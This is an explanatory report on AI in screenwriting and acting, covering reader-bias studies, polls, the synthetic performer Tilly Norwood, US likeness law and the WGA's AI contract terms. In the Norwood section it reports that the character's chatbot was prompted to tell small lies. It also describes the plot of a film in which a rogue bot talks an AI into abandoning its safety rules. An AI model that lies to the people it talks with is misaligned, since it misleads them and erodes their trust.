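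A blind test of single pages would probably undervalue a scene that depends on the rest of the story, and might overvalue a page of beautiful sentences that leads nowhere. Near the end of *Good Will Hunting*, which Affleck co-wrote, the therapist tells Will "It's not your fault" again and again until Will breaks down. Someone who read only that page would see a man repeating a plain sentence. The scene works because the audience has spent an hour and a half learning that Will was beaten as a child and watching him drive people away.

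Prose style also matters less in film. Viewers don't read the descriptions in a script, so most of the imagery and rhythm that impressed the experts would not reach them. They would still get the dialogue and structure, though an actor's delivery can make a line better or worse.

Screenplay studies are closer to what Affleck was talking about. *CML-Bench* (2025) compared scripts by seven language models with scripts by people, using software to score features such as coherent dialogue and consistent characters. Given basic instructions, all seven models scored below the human scripts, with large gaps in dialogue, character and plot. The scores matched viewers' and readers' preferences fairly well in the project's own user studies. But the researchers designed the measures around good human scripts, so an AI script that was good in an unusual way might lose marks.

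Professional judgment would be a better test. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) had more than 20 Chinese television screenwriters each score every script, but the scripts were 32 separate scenes from four series. To test Affleck's argument, researchers would need to give such a panel complete feature scripts, and preferably film a few of them.

### Literary prizes that allow AI

Literary prize judges assess whole works and look for the best story, not just an adequate one. Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi award accepts stories written with AI. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly AI-made, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

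How much credit AI deserves for these wins depends on how much of each story it wrote. For *Genome Tower*, which won the top prize, the author apparently used AI only to name an imaginary disease. Another winner's author said that working with AI on *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.* felt more like "choosing" than writing. For the third, *Erinnerung*, ChatGPT supplied the initial material, and the author, Rino Takinouchi, corrected confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and the ending, and added material on gene editing. Of the three, *Erinnerung* is the best evidence that a prize-winning story can start from AI prose, though Takinouchi still had to make the story work.

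An earlier winner gives Affleck's argument more support. In 2022, Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories in three weeks with AI. AI generated most of the text in a hundred of them, but Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story. But a Slovak collection of poems generated by GPT-2 won a national prize in 2021, although the model is primitive by current standards. Two people trained it on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected the poems and edited them lightly. This method may suit poetry better than film, because an editor can discard bad poems without harming the collection, while the parts of a screenplay have to fit together.

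In October 2026 three French technology entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction co-written with AI. They hope for work that "dares to do what has never been read before", according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). The prize had no jury yet, and it is too early to say whether it will attract such work.

### What a label does

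Haverals and Martin measured how much an authorship label can shift a reader's choice. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same dull story about a man on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of the styles, then asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's fitted each style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

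| Labels | People who chose the AI text | AI models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

For people, the gap between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points, although the texts were the same. Queneau's reputation may explain part of that gap, since the label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and the bias remained, but they repeated it only with the AI models. The models' larger bias, 34.3 points, would matter to a studio that used AI to sort submissions, because an honest AI label could get a script rejected before a person had read it.

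*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, provides the largest body of evidence on how AI labels affect readers' ratings. The researchers ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, all participants read text by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some that a person had written it. Saying that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7.

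The penalty was small but hard to remove. The project's *Online Appendix* describes attempts to reduce it by giving the AI a name and a face, by having people read about its emotional abilities first, and by asking them to judge coherence instead of artistry. None worked reliably. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but the next experiment didn't confirm this.

The last experiment is the most relevant to screenwriters, because people had written all the stories. The researchers took five winners of a *Writer's Digest* competition and told 1,572 readers that the author was a person, an AI, or a person using AI. Ratings fell by 0.393 points for "AI" and 0.390 for "a person using AI". *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), by contrast, found that disclosure lowered ratings especially when the AI had generated new content. If the later experiment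 is right, a writer who admits to asking Claude about a medical detail may be marked down as much as one who had it write the script.

Raj and colleagues think the main reason is authenticity. Whenever they measured it, readers found the AI-labelled text less authentic, and this accounted statistically for the lower ratings. Readers valued the same text less when they thought no person had written it, which supports Rogan's comparison with a handmade table, although most people who admire handmade tables own factory-made ones.

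A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human name on the story and 4.52 with Claude's, a difference that could easily be chance. This result is compatible with the 6.2 per cent fall in the larger project, because the ratings fell by a similar amount, about 4 per cent, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size.

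Todasco and Cesare also asked participants how long they thought the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes for a human author and 6 minutes for the AI, and people who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the AI-labelled story, while enthusiasts recommended it about as readily as the human-labelled one. The average penalty may therefore shrink or grow as attitudes to AI change. Another 14 per cent of the original participants forgot or misread who the author was supposed to be, although the name appeared directly above the story.

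Readers who rate AI-written stories lower are not necessarily less willing to pay for them. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story and then measured how much money and work they would give up to finish it. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), an AI had written the story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, and only half of the readers knew this. Those readers rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others and were willing to pay as much for the ending. Yet almost 40 per cent of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story, according to Stuff (2025). In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to get a second piece of writing, and the AI label made no difference to whether they did.

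The sums were tiny, and deciding whether to finish a story is different from choosing a film. A label might matter more before people start watching, when they aren't yet curious about the plot. Still, the experiments give a reason not to treat disapproval as a forecast of sales. They also can't confirm Rogan's prediction that people will value human work more as AI spreads. The penalty persisted throughout the 15-month project by Raj and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it is growing.

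### What viewers say about AI films

People object more strongly in polls than in the experiments, especially to AI scripts. *AI and Filmmaking poll results* lists how many people considered various uses of AI acceptable.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% |
| Composing the music | 37% | 44% |
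| Generating all pictures and sound from a human script | 33% | 42% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Making a whole film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% |

Much like Affleck, the public mostly accepts AI as a production tool but rejects it as a writer. People even prefer a film in which AI generated every image from a person's script to one in which AI wrote the script. This preference is good for screenwriters if it affects what viewers choose to watch.

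Survey results depend a lot on the question asked. Duke University cites a British YouGov poll in which 48 per cent accepted the use of AI in film-making and 39 per cent didn't, but also an iHeartMedia study in which 75 per cent did not want AI in their media. A Hub Entertainment Research survey, summarised in Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026), found that acceptance depends heavily on how AI is used and how openly.

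Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* reports that researchers asked people to imagine learning that AI alone had made their favourite work of art. More than 62 per cent said they would like it less, 32 per cent said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5 per cent said they would like it more. One respondent, who had chosen *Good Will Hunting*, was horrified at the idea. For those whose feelings wouldn't change, the work's meaning apparently did not depend on anyone's lived experience.

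There is little evidence of how audiences respond to films with AI-written scripts. The best-known case is *The Last Screenwriter* (2024), by the Swiss director Peter Luisi, who credited the screenplay to ChatGPT. Luisi supplied the premise, in which a screenwriter meets an AI that writes better than he does, and people directed and acted in the film. The Prince Charles Cinema in London cancelled the premiere after customers complained about the use of AI in place of a writer. They hadn't seen the film and were objecting to the credit. The cancellation shows that a few angry people can keep an AI-credited film off a screen, but not whether more people would have bought tickets or enjoyed it.

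### When nobody mentions the AI

Audiences' dislike of stories labeled as AI-written protects writers only if audiences see the label, and studios have good reasons to leave it off. Disclosing the use of AI would lower audience ratings a little and might bring a boycott, while in blind tests many readers like AI writing as much as human writing or more. Affleck would not say where *Animals* uses AI.

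Audiences are unlikely to work out unaided whether AI can write anything meaningful. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found, for visual art, that people who love an AI-made image tend to think a person made it. If viewers do the same with films, they will blame AI for the bad scripts and credit people with the good ones. Everyone could then go on believing that AI can't write anything meaningful, even if it can.

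Detection software doesn't reliably identify AI writing. In the tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the passages from chatbots that had only received instructions, which experts disliked, but only 3 per cent of those from models trained on an author's books, which experts preferred. It flagged no human passages as AI. Film viewers also don't see the script, so the only text they can scan is the dialogue, which actors may have changed.

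A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI wrote a story, even with the full text. Readers accused Jamir Nazir, the winner for the Caribbean, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* reports that its detector flagged the story as 100 per cent AI-generated. Nazir insists that he wrote it. *Granta*, which published the story, asked Claude about it, and Claude's answer was that a human had almost certainly not written it without help. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes *Granta*'s Sigrid Rausing as admitting that "perhaps we never will know".

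The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and he went on to win the overall award (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Granta* will no longer publish the winners. Kejera argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. Pangram's perfect record on human passages doesn't resolve that objection, because those passages came from writers at American universities.

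Suspicion can hurt writers who didn't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people distrust AI writing when they believe some of the texts are AI-made and can't tell which. This is already true of Amazon's bookshop and may be becoming true of film. Duke University reports calls to boycott *Stop! That! Train!* after an online reviewer suspected AI. If studios hide their use of AI, viewers who care about human writing will have to guess which films used it, and they will direct some of their anger at human writers.

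Human writers would benefit from a way to prove that they wrote their own work. The Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, now requires publishers to sign an AI declaration for every entry and excludes AI-generated text even if a person has rewritten it. The prize also requires the writer's consent before anyone runs a story through a detector, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). The rules followed a dispute over a detector's score for the previous winner. A declaration depends on honesty, but a publisher that signs a false one has something to lose, unlike a film studio that says nothing about its script.

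## AI actors and the law of likeness

Affleck gave Tilly Norwood as his example of the AI film-making he didn't believe in. Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, created the character at her London company, Particle6. By late November 2026, Norwood had appeared in a comedy sketch and a music video but no feature film, although Particle6 was developing one.

Norwood is also a difficult case for Affleck's claim that laws protecting people's likeness "already exist", because the character is a synthetic performer, not a copy of a particular person.

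### The launch and the backlash

Sobhanian's *Tilly Norwood* dates the character's debut to a short teaser video in July 2025. The trade press took notice in late September, when van der Velden presented Norwood at the Zurich Summit, an industry event at the city's film festival, and said talent agencies were interested. She had also founded Xicoia, a studio that manages digital characters. She planned more than 40 of them, according to Comics Beat, and predicted "stars who never tire, never age".

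Actors were furious. Melissa Barrera, who starred in *Scream*, hoped that any agent who signed Norwood would lose all their clients, and the agencies quickly backed away, as TheWrap reports. Van der Velden received death threats. On 30 September SAG-AFTRA declared that Norwood "is not an actor" but a character made by a program trained on the work of countless performers. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* quotes the union's charge that Norwood uses "stolen performances to put actors out of work". The union added that the character has no life experience to draw on, as Damon also argues. It also warned producers that its contracts require "notice and bargaining" before they use a synthetic performer, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort*.

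Van der Velden answered that Norwood was a work of art. Fortune (2025) quotes her hope that people would accept AI as "one more way to express ourselves", alongside theatre and painting, and 10and5 reports that she compared the character to animation and puppetry. The puppet comparison fits some of what Norwood does, but Norwood, unlike a puppet, is advertised as a star who never tires. A producer gains from that advantage over human actors only by giving the character a part that a person might have had.

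She has since changed how she promotes Norwood. In December 2025 she promised that Norwood would take no roles from real actors. Particle6 now uses its website, written in the character's voice, to describe an "awareness project" and ask for "Real rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure". The site's shop sells Tilly hats and anti-Tilly hats for £18 each.

### How Particle6 produces the character

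The name Tilly Norwood covers a face, some filmed performances and a chatbot, and Particle6 makes each of them differently.

Tilly Norwood's face took about 2,000 attempts, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. In early clips, Norwood only delivered monologues to the camera, and Michigan Public (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the software could manage a scene with other actors. That would be much harder, since most film acting is reacting to somebody.

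For the music video *Take the Lead*, released in March 2026, van der Velden played Norwood herself through motion capture, which records a performer's movements and expressions and transfers them to a digital figure. Generative AI tools had gained this ability only a few months earlier, and TheWrap observed that it made Norwood less of a wholly synthetic actor. Andy Serkis played Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings* in a similar way. Any memory van der Velden drew on for an expression in the video was her own, so the video is not evidence against Damon's claim about lived experience.

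The chatbot is a language model with a 15-page prompt, which van der Velden refined over thousands of tries. Edwards (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, describes meeting it at the Web Summit in Lisbon that November. It worked out from a laptop camera's image that he was at the conference, joked fluently about its critics, and offered him "a very good read of a person in their grave". Zotali (2026), in *Tilly Norwood*, reports that it answered questions in French, Italian and German at a press conference in September but refused a request to improvise.

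The chatbot has no human performer behind it, unlike the music video, in which van der Velden performed. But holding a conversation is very different from film acting, and Particle6 has not shown the chatbot playing a character other than itself.

### *Misaligned*

On 6 July 2026 Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in its first feature, a comedy-drama called *Misaligned*. The title refers to the problem of making AI follow human values. According to IBC, a seductive rogue bot from the dark web persuades Norwood's character to abandon its safety rules and develop ambitions of its own. CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) says that Particle6 will produce the film entirely with AI, but also that human writers, technicians and actors will help.

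Van der Velden said that AI can support a high-quality drama, but "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". She called this the point of the project, not a limitation of the technology. Her position is similar to Affleck's on InterPositive.

SAG-AFTRA had already answered this point the previous autumn, when it said it opposes "the replacement of human performers by synthetics". The union was talking about performers, whereas much of the craft van der Velden describes belongs to writers, directors, editors and technicians. A film can employ plenty of them and still give the leading role to software.

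Particle6 does seem to need plenty of people, far more than Reese's one person at a computer. It had retrained more than 30 staff to work with AI and planned to recruit directors, writers and editors from the wider industry, according to Drop Media's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026). In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, Van der Velden said her team had grown sixfold since she took up AI.

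The film had made little visible progress by late 2026. When Particle6 announced it, it had no distributor or release date, and 10and5 found no director or human cast. In September the character's website still listed *Misaligned* as "in development", along with a short film called *Architectrix*. That month van der Velden returned to the Zurich festival to present Norwood again, according to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*. In November the chatbot told Edwards that it was looking for a love interest, but only the digital twin of a real actor. Its statements about casting are unreliable, because van der Velden says she wrote a liking for small lies into its prompt.

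Her own announcements have also been premature. In 2025 she said that agencies were in talks to represent Norwood, but none signed the character. In March 2026 she told TheWrap that Hollywood directors were "working" with Norwood and that audiences would see it act within a couple of months. In July, CP24 reported that nobody had yet cast it in a film. The critic Richard Crouse suspects that *Misaligned* is partly a publicity stunt (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Controversial AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role*).

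### How Affleck's prediction is doing

No outside studio is known to have cast Norwood by the end of November 2026. That fits what Affleck told Rogan but supports it only modestly. Fourteen months is a short time in film. The agencies also dropped Norwood amid a public row, so their refusal shows that signing the character was unpopular, but it is little evidence of what the software could do. Producers may also have found the early videos poor, as critics did and as van der Velden acknowledged.

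Audiences are doubtful too. In a survey for TheWrap, 56 per cent of people thought AI actors would never perform as well as humans. Crouse says that the few AI films shown at festivals have been received coldly and that the eyes "don't look real". Better software may fix the eyes, but he also thinks young viewers want authenticity, which it would not provide.

Companies outside film have hired out work to synthetic performers more readily. The fashion brand Guess used a computer-generated model in an advertisement in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue*. A month later *Billboard* reported a multimillion-dollar record deal for Xania Monet, an AI singer whose lyrics come from a human poet, Telisha Jones. A photograph or a song requires far less performance than a leading film role, but digital effects were also first used for small jobs.

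Releasing *Misaligned* would not by itself refute Affleck, since anyone can put a film online. If large numbers of people paid to see it and liked Norwood in it, he would have been wrong to treat the character as a joke. He could still say that AI had not made the film from whole cloth, because people wrote, directed and perhaps performed it. His argument would be weakened most if an outside studio gave a synthetic performer a substantial human role, with no actor in a motion-capture suit, and audiences accepted it, but nothing close to that is on record.

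### Where the right of publicity came from

Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, is due to appear in *As Deep as the Grave* through generative AI, and a trailer played at the CinemaCon trade show in April 2026. Crouse calls the result "a mirage of Val Kilmer". It is a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a real performer. The law treats it very differently from Norwood because a particular person's consent matters.

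Affleck's example, selling Rogan's picture, involved the simplest kind of copying. Rogan could sue under the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image and voice.

The law of likeness began with a lawsuit against a flour company. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose face the company had put on about 25,000 posters without asking her. The decision caused an outcry, and the next year the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. A federal court coined the phrase "right of publicity" in 1953, in a case about baseball cards.

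Federal law still gives people no general right over their likeness, so protection depends on the state. Some states have a statute, others rely on court decisions, and many have both. In Texas, where Rogan lives, the statute covers only the dead, so he would have to rely on court decisions to sue Affleck. Protection lasts 70 years after death in California, 50 in Texas and 40 in New York.

Courts have extended the right beyond photographs. Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, and the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue over the imitation.

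But the right is weaker in films than in advertisements, because films have strong protection as free speech. In 2018 a California court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television series in which another actress played her, holding that the makers didn't need her permission. The court might have been less favorable to a computer-generated copy of her, but the older law was not written with such copies in mind. Affleck was therefore right about selling Rogan's picture, but his argument is much less certain to hold for a drama that uses a copy of Rogan.

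### The newer laws

Since 2020, several states have passed laws about digital copies. The table also shows whether each law would apply to a character like Norwood.

| Law | In force | What it forbids | Applies to Norwood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | 1903 | Using a living person's name, picture or (since 1995) voice for advertising or trade without written consent | No |
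| California, Civil Code, section 3344 | 1972 | Using a living person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent | No |
| New York, Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | 2021, strengthened in December 2025 | Unauthorised commercial use of a dead person's likeness, including some digital replicas of dead performers | No |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | July 2024 | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, including a simulated voice, and supplying tools made mainly for that purpose | No |
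| California, AB 1836 | January 2025 | Putting a digital replica of a dead personality in a film, series or recording without consent from the rights holders | No |
| California, AB 2602 | January 2025 | Enforcing certain vague contract clauses that let a replica do a performer's work | No |
| New York, synthetic performer law | June 2026 | Knowingly using a synthetic performer in an advertisement without saying so | Yes, in advertisements |

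California's AB 2602 addresses part of Rogan's worry about studios that want to own an extra's digital copy forever. It makes a clause unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the clause lets a replica do work the performer would have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. New York has a similar rule. The California law does not protect an extra who signs a detailed clause or has a lawyer, even if the terms are bad.

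California's protection is also oddly uneven. AB 1836 expressly covers replicas of the dead in films, but a living actor whose replica appears in a film without a contract has to rely on section 3344, which mainly covers products and advertising, or on older case law.

Most of these statutes were in force when Affleck spoke to Rogan, so he could point to them as existing law. But legislators passed them because they thought the earlier law wasn't enough, and some actors evidently still felt unprotected. The week of the interview, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Matthew McConaughey had registered trademarks in clips of himself, which his lawyers hoped would give him a claim in federal court against AI copies.

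### The NO FAKES bill

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would fill much of the gap between state laws. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Online platforms would have to take down AI copies that the person had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

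A Senate committee unanimously approved the bill for an AI deepfake reporting system on 18 June 2026. A few senators worried about free speech but thought they could resolve the issue before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Their worry is reasonable, because a platform that faces a penalty for leaving a fake up, but none for removing a lawful parody, will tend to remove both.

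On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor when its sponsor, fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, tried to move it forward, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Congress had passed one narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. It does not cover non-intimate AI copies of actors in other people's films.

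### Why Norwood falls outside these laws

A right of publicity belongs to a person, so anyone who sues under it has to show that the copy is of them. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in 2025 explicitly requires a digital replica to be "readily identifiable" as an individual. Norwood is not identifiable as any real person.

The American court ruling that stretched the protection of a person's identity furthest involved a robot. In the late 1980s Samsung ran an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and an evening gown turned letters on a set like that of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The show's hostess, Vanna White, sued. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but that she could still claim Samsung had exploited her identity, because the wig, the gown and the letters together could only have meant her.

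The makers of a synthetic performer could face the same legal problem if they dressed it in a famous actor's costume and gave it the actor's catchphrase. Norwood has no such identifying features. Michigan Public said the character had a "Margot Robbie smile", but a smile that reminds people of Robbie would hardly be enough, especially when the rest of the face doesn't remind them of her.

In October 2025 the Scottish actress Briony Monroe said she believed Particle6 had used her image to create Norwood, and the British actors' union Equity supported her. Particle6 said it had designed the character from scratch. Monroe's case would be difficult even if she were right, because Britain has no general right of publicity, and a face that blends features from many people may not be recognisable as any of them.

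SAG-AFTRA's main complaint is about the training data, and likeness law doesn't help there either. If a model learns from ten thousand performances and produces a face that belongs to none of the performers, no performer can show that it copies their likeness, even though each contributed something. They would have to turn to copyright, which usually belongs to the studio that made the film.

New York's advertising law is the exception because it gives nobody rights and only requires advertisers to tell viewers when a person in an advertisement isn't real. The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 after that. The law exempts advertisements for films and series that use the synthetic performer in the same way, so a trailer for *Misaligned* would probably need no label. Affleck's statement that the laws already exist is therefore not true of the character he chose as his example.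 Whether the law should cover such a character is a separate question, because inventing a face harms nobody's reputation and the objection is about work.

### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

Even people the law clearly protects can find it hard to use. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their faces and voices and chose who could use them, and OpenAI said it would not generate living people who had not opted in.

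Within days, people were making videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, although he had not opted in. In one, a synthetic Michael Jackson took a selfie video with him. Users also made many videos of dead people, whom the policy left largely unprotected. Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Sora put a visible watermark on its videos, the kind of safeguard Affleck later mentioned to Rogan, but websites soon offered to remove it.

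Cranston took the problem to SAG-AFTRA. Two of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had already publicly attacked Sora. On 16 October OpenAI stopped users from generating Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained of disrespectful videos, and it let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. Four days later the company issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and the agencies. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying people who had not opted in, promised to deal with complaints quickly, and repeated its support for NO FAKES.

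Cranston got what he wanted in three weeks without suing anyone, which gives some support to Affleck's confidence that the guilds would cope. But the settlement depended on a company's promise and on pressure from a union and two agencies, which few performers could bring. An actor with no famous roles might not even find out about a copy, since nobody would share it widely.

The outcome of a lawsuit would have been uncertain. The user who typed the prompt might be anonymous or have no money, so the obvious defendant is the company. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes a state's right of publicity. Courts have also not settled whether Section 230 applies at all when the company's own model generated the video. NO FAKES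 would settle the first question by creating a federal intellectual property right, which falls within the exception.

Under section 3344, a person who wins a likeness case in California receives $750 or their proven losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. A well-known actor can show what an endorsement normally costs, but an extra probably can't. The loser also pays the other side's legal fees. A studio suing over a copied film can ask for up to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful.

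That difference helps to explain what happened with Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance model used to make the clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt that alarmed Rhett Reese. TheWrap reports that studios quickly demanded that the company stop. ByteDance said within days that it would strengthen its safeguards. The studios could make this demand because of their copyrights, but they don't own the rights to Cruise's or Pitt's likeness. Those rights belong to the actors, who would have had to pursue a company based in Beijing over a clip that an Irish director made from a two-line prompt.

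## What union contracts and copyright law do for writers

Likeness law protects performers' faces and voices. Screenwriters don't appear on screen, so their protection against AI comes mainly from copyright law and their union's contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA). The contract is the best test of Affleck's forecast that the guilds would manage AI. The WGA first wrote AI terms into it in 2023 and kept them in 2026 with a small addition.

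### The 2023 terms

Before the 2023 deal, writers feared being hired at low pay to rewrite AI drafts, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the guild's bargaining committee, thought the studios might tell writers "we don't need you" before the next contract talks in 2026. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios at first thought it was too early to negotiate over AI. After the strike, they agreed to add a new Article 72 to the contract.

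The article on AI in the agreement published by the Writers Guild of America (2023) starts from the premise that AI is not a person. AI therefore can't be a "writer" under the contract, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that earn a writer pay and credit.

The next clause protects fees and credit. Studios often give a writer something to start from, such as a novel or an earlier script, and they owe more to a writer who starts from nothing. If a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from, the contract treats the writer as having started from nothing. The AI text doesn't lower the minimum fee, reduce the writer's credit, or disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which include payments for sequels.

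The studio must also tell the writer that AI produced the text. WGAW tells members that a company must disclose whether "any materials" it gives a writer came from AI, but the duty in Article 72 is narrower. It applies to unpublished AI text that the studio has told the writer to use as the basis for a script, so it might not cover a page of AI-written notes on an existing script. The studio has to tell only the writer, not viewers.

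A studio can't require a writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT, but it can require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent and must follow its policies. If the studio agrees, the result counts as the writer's own work. Read strictly, the consent rule covers even finding a plot device, the one use of AI that Affleck allowed.

Each company must also meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's use of AI. But the 2023 contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own. The guild left that question to the courts and reserved the right to argue that such training infringes rights some writers keep.

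### When a studio generates the first draft

The contract includes worked examples, one of which covers the situation writers feared. The table's first three rows come from those examples, and the last two follow from the text of the article.

| What the studio does | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Gives a writer an AI screenplay to rewrite | At least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra payment for a writer who starts from nothing |
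| Gives a writer an AI story to turn into a television script | At least the minimum for both the story and the script |
| Hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version | At least the minimum for a rewrite, and the first writer's script counts towards credit |
| Lets a writer use AI | The same as for any other script |
| Films an AI screenplay without hiring a writer | Nothing under Article 72 |

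Under the first rule, a studio can't save money by calling the job a rewrite if the writer works at the minimum. But the contract only sets minimums, and established writers usually negotiate more. A studio could still argue that having a draft in hand makes the job worth less than the writer's usual fee. Article 72 doesn't help the writer as long as the offer stays above the minimum.

Published AI text is another weak point, because the fee and credit rules apply only to AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". A studio could in principle put an AI novel online and then hire a writer to adapt it like any other book. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade these rules, but the guild would have to prove the studio's motive. The promise also doesn't obviously cover an AI novel that a stranger published and the studio bought in good faith.

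Article 72 also does not forbid a studio from filming a script that no person wrote. What Schur feared could therefore still happen under the contract, and copyright is the main legal obstacle to it.

John August of the negotiating committee said before the 2026 talks that the studios were not feeding writers' scripts into AI to generate replacements, according to The A.V. Club. If he is right, no studio has made a determined attempt to get around the rules in the three years they have been in force.

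### What the writers won in 2026

The Writers Guild of America and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers reached a new deal on 4 April 2026, after only three weeks of talks. Members ratified it on 24 April with 90.38 per cent in favour, or 4,282 votes to 456, according to the guild's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). The deal runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Screen Daily points out that only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, so the large majority is weak evidence of how those who didn't vote felt.

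A summary by the Writers Guild of America lists one new AI term, which requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

Under the notice clause in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a company must notify the guild of a licence only if the company receives compensation, the licensee is a "non-affiliated third party", and the system is "public-facing" and commercially available. A studio that trains its own private model on its own scripts owes the guild no notice under this clause. Netflix, for example, would not have to give notice if it trained InterPositive's models on screenplays, because it owns InterPositive, though nothing suggests that it plans to. The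 guild could still ask about such training at the twice-yearly meetings.

Another change in the 2026 contract could help writers who are hired to rewrite AI drafts, although it doesn't mention AI. A writer hired for a "page-one rewrite", which replaces all or nearly all of an existing script, must now receive at least $57,500 on a high-budget film and $31,500 on a low-budget one, more than the minimum for an ordinary rewrite. The higher minimum could protect a writer whose studio hides that AI wrote a bad draft, because the writer wouldn't have to prove where the draft came from. But it applies only if the writer's contract specifies a page-one rewrite, and a studio that wants to save money can call the job an ordinary rewrite.

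### What they did not win

The guild did not get the payment for AI training that August had called for. The new clause lets it discuss only "remuneration, if any".

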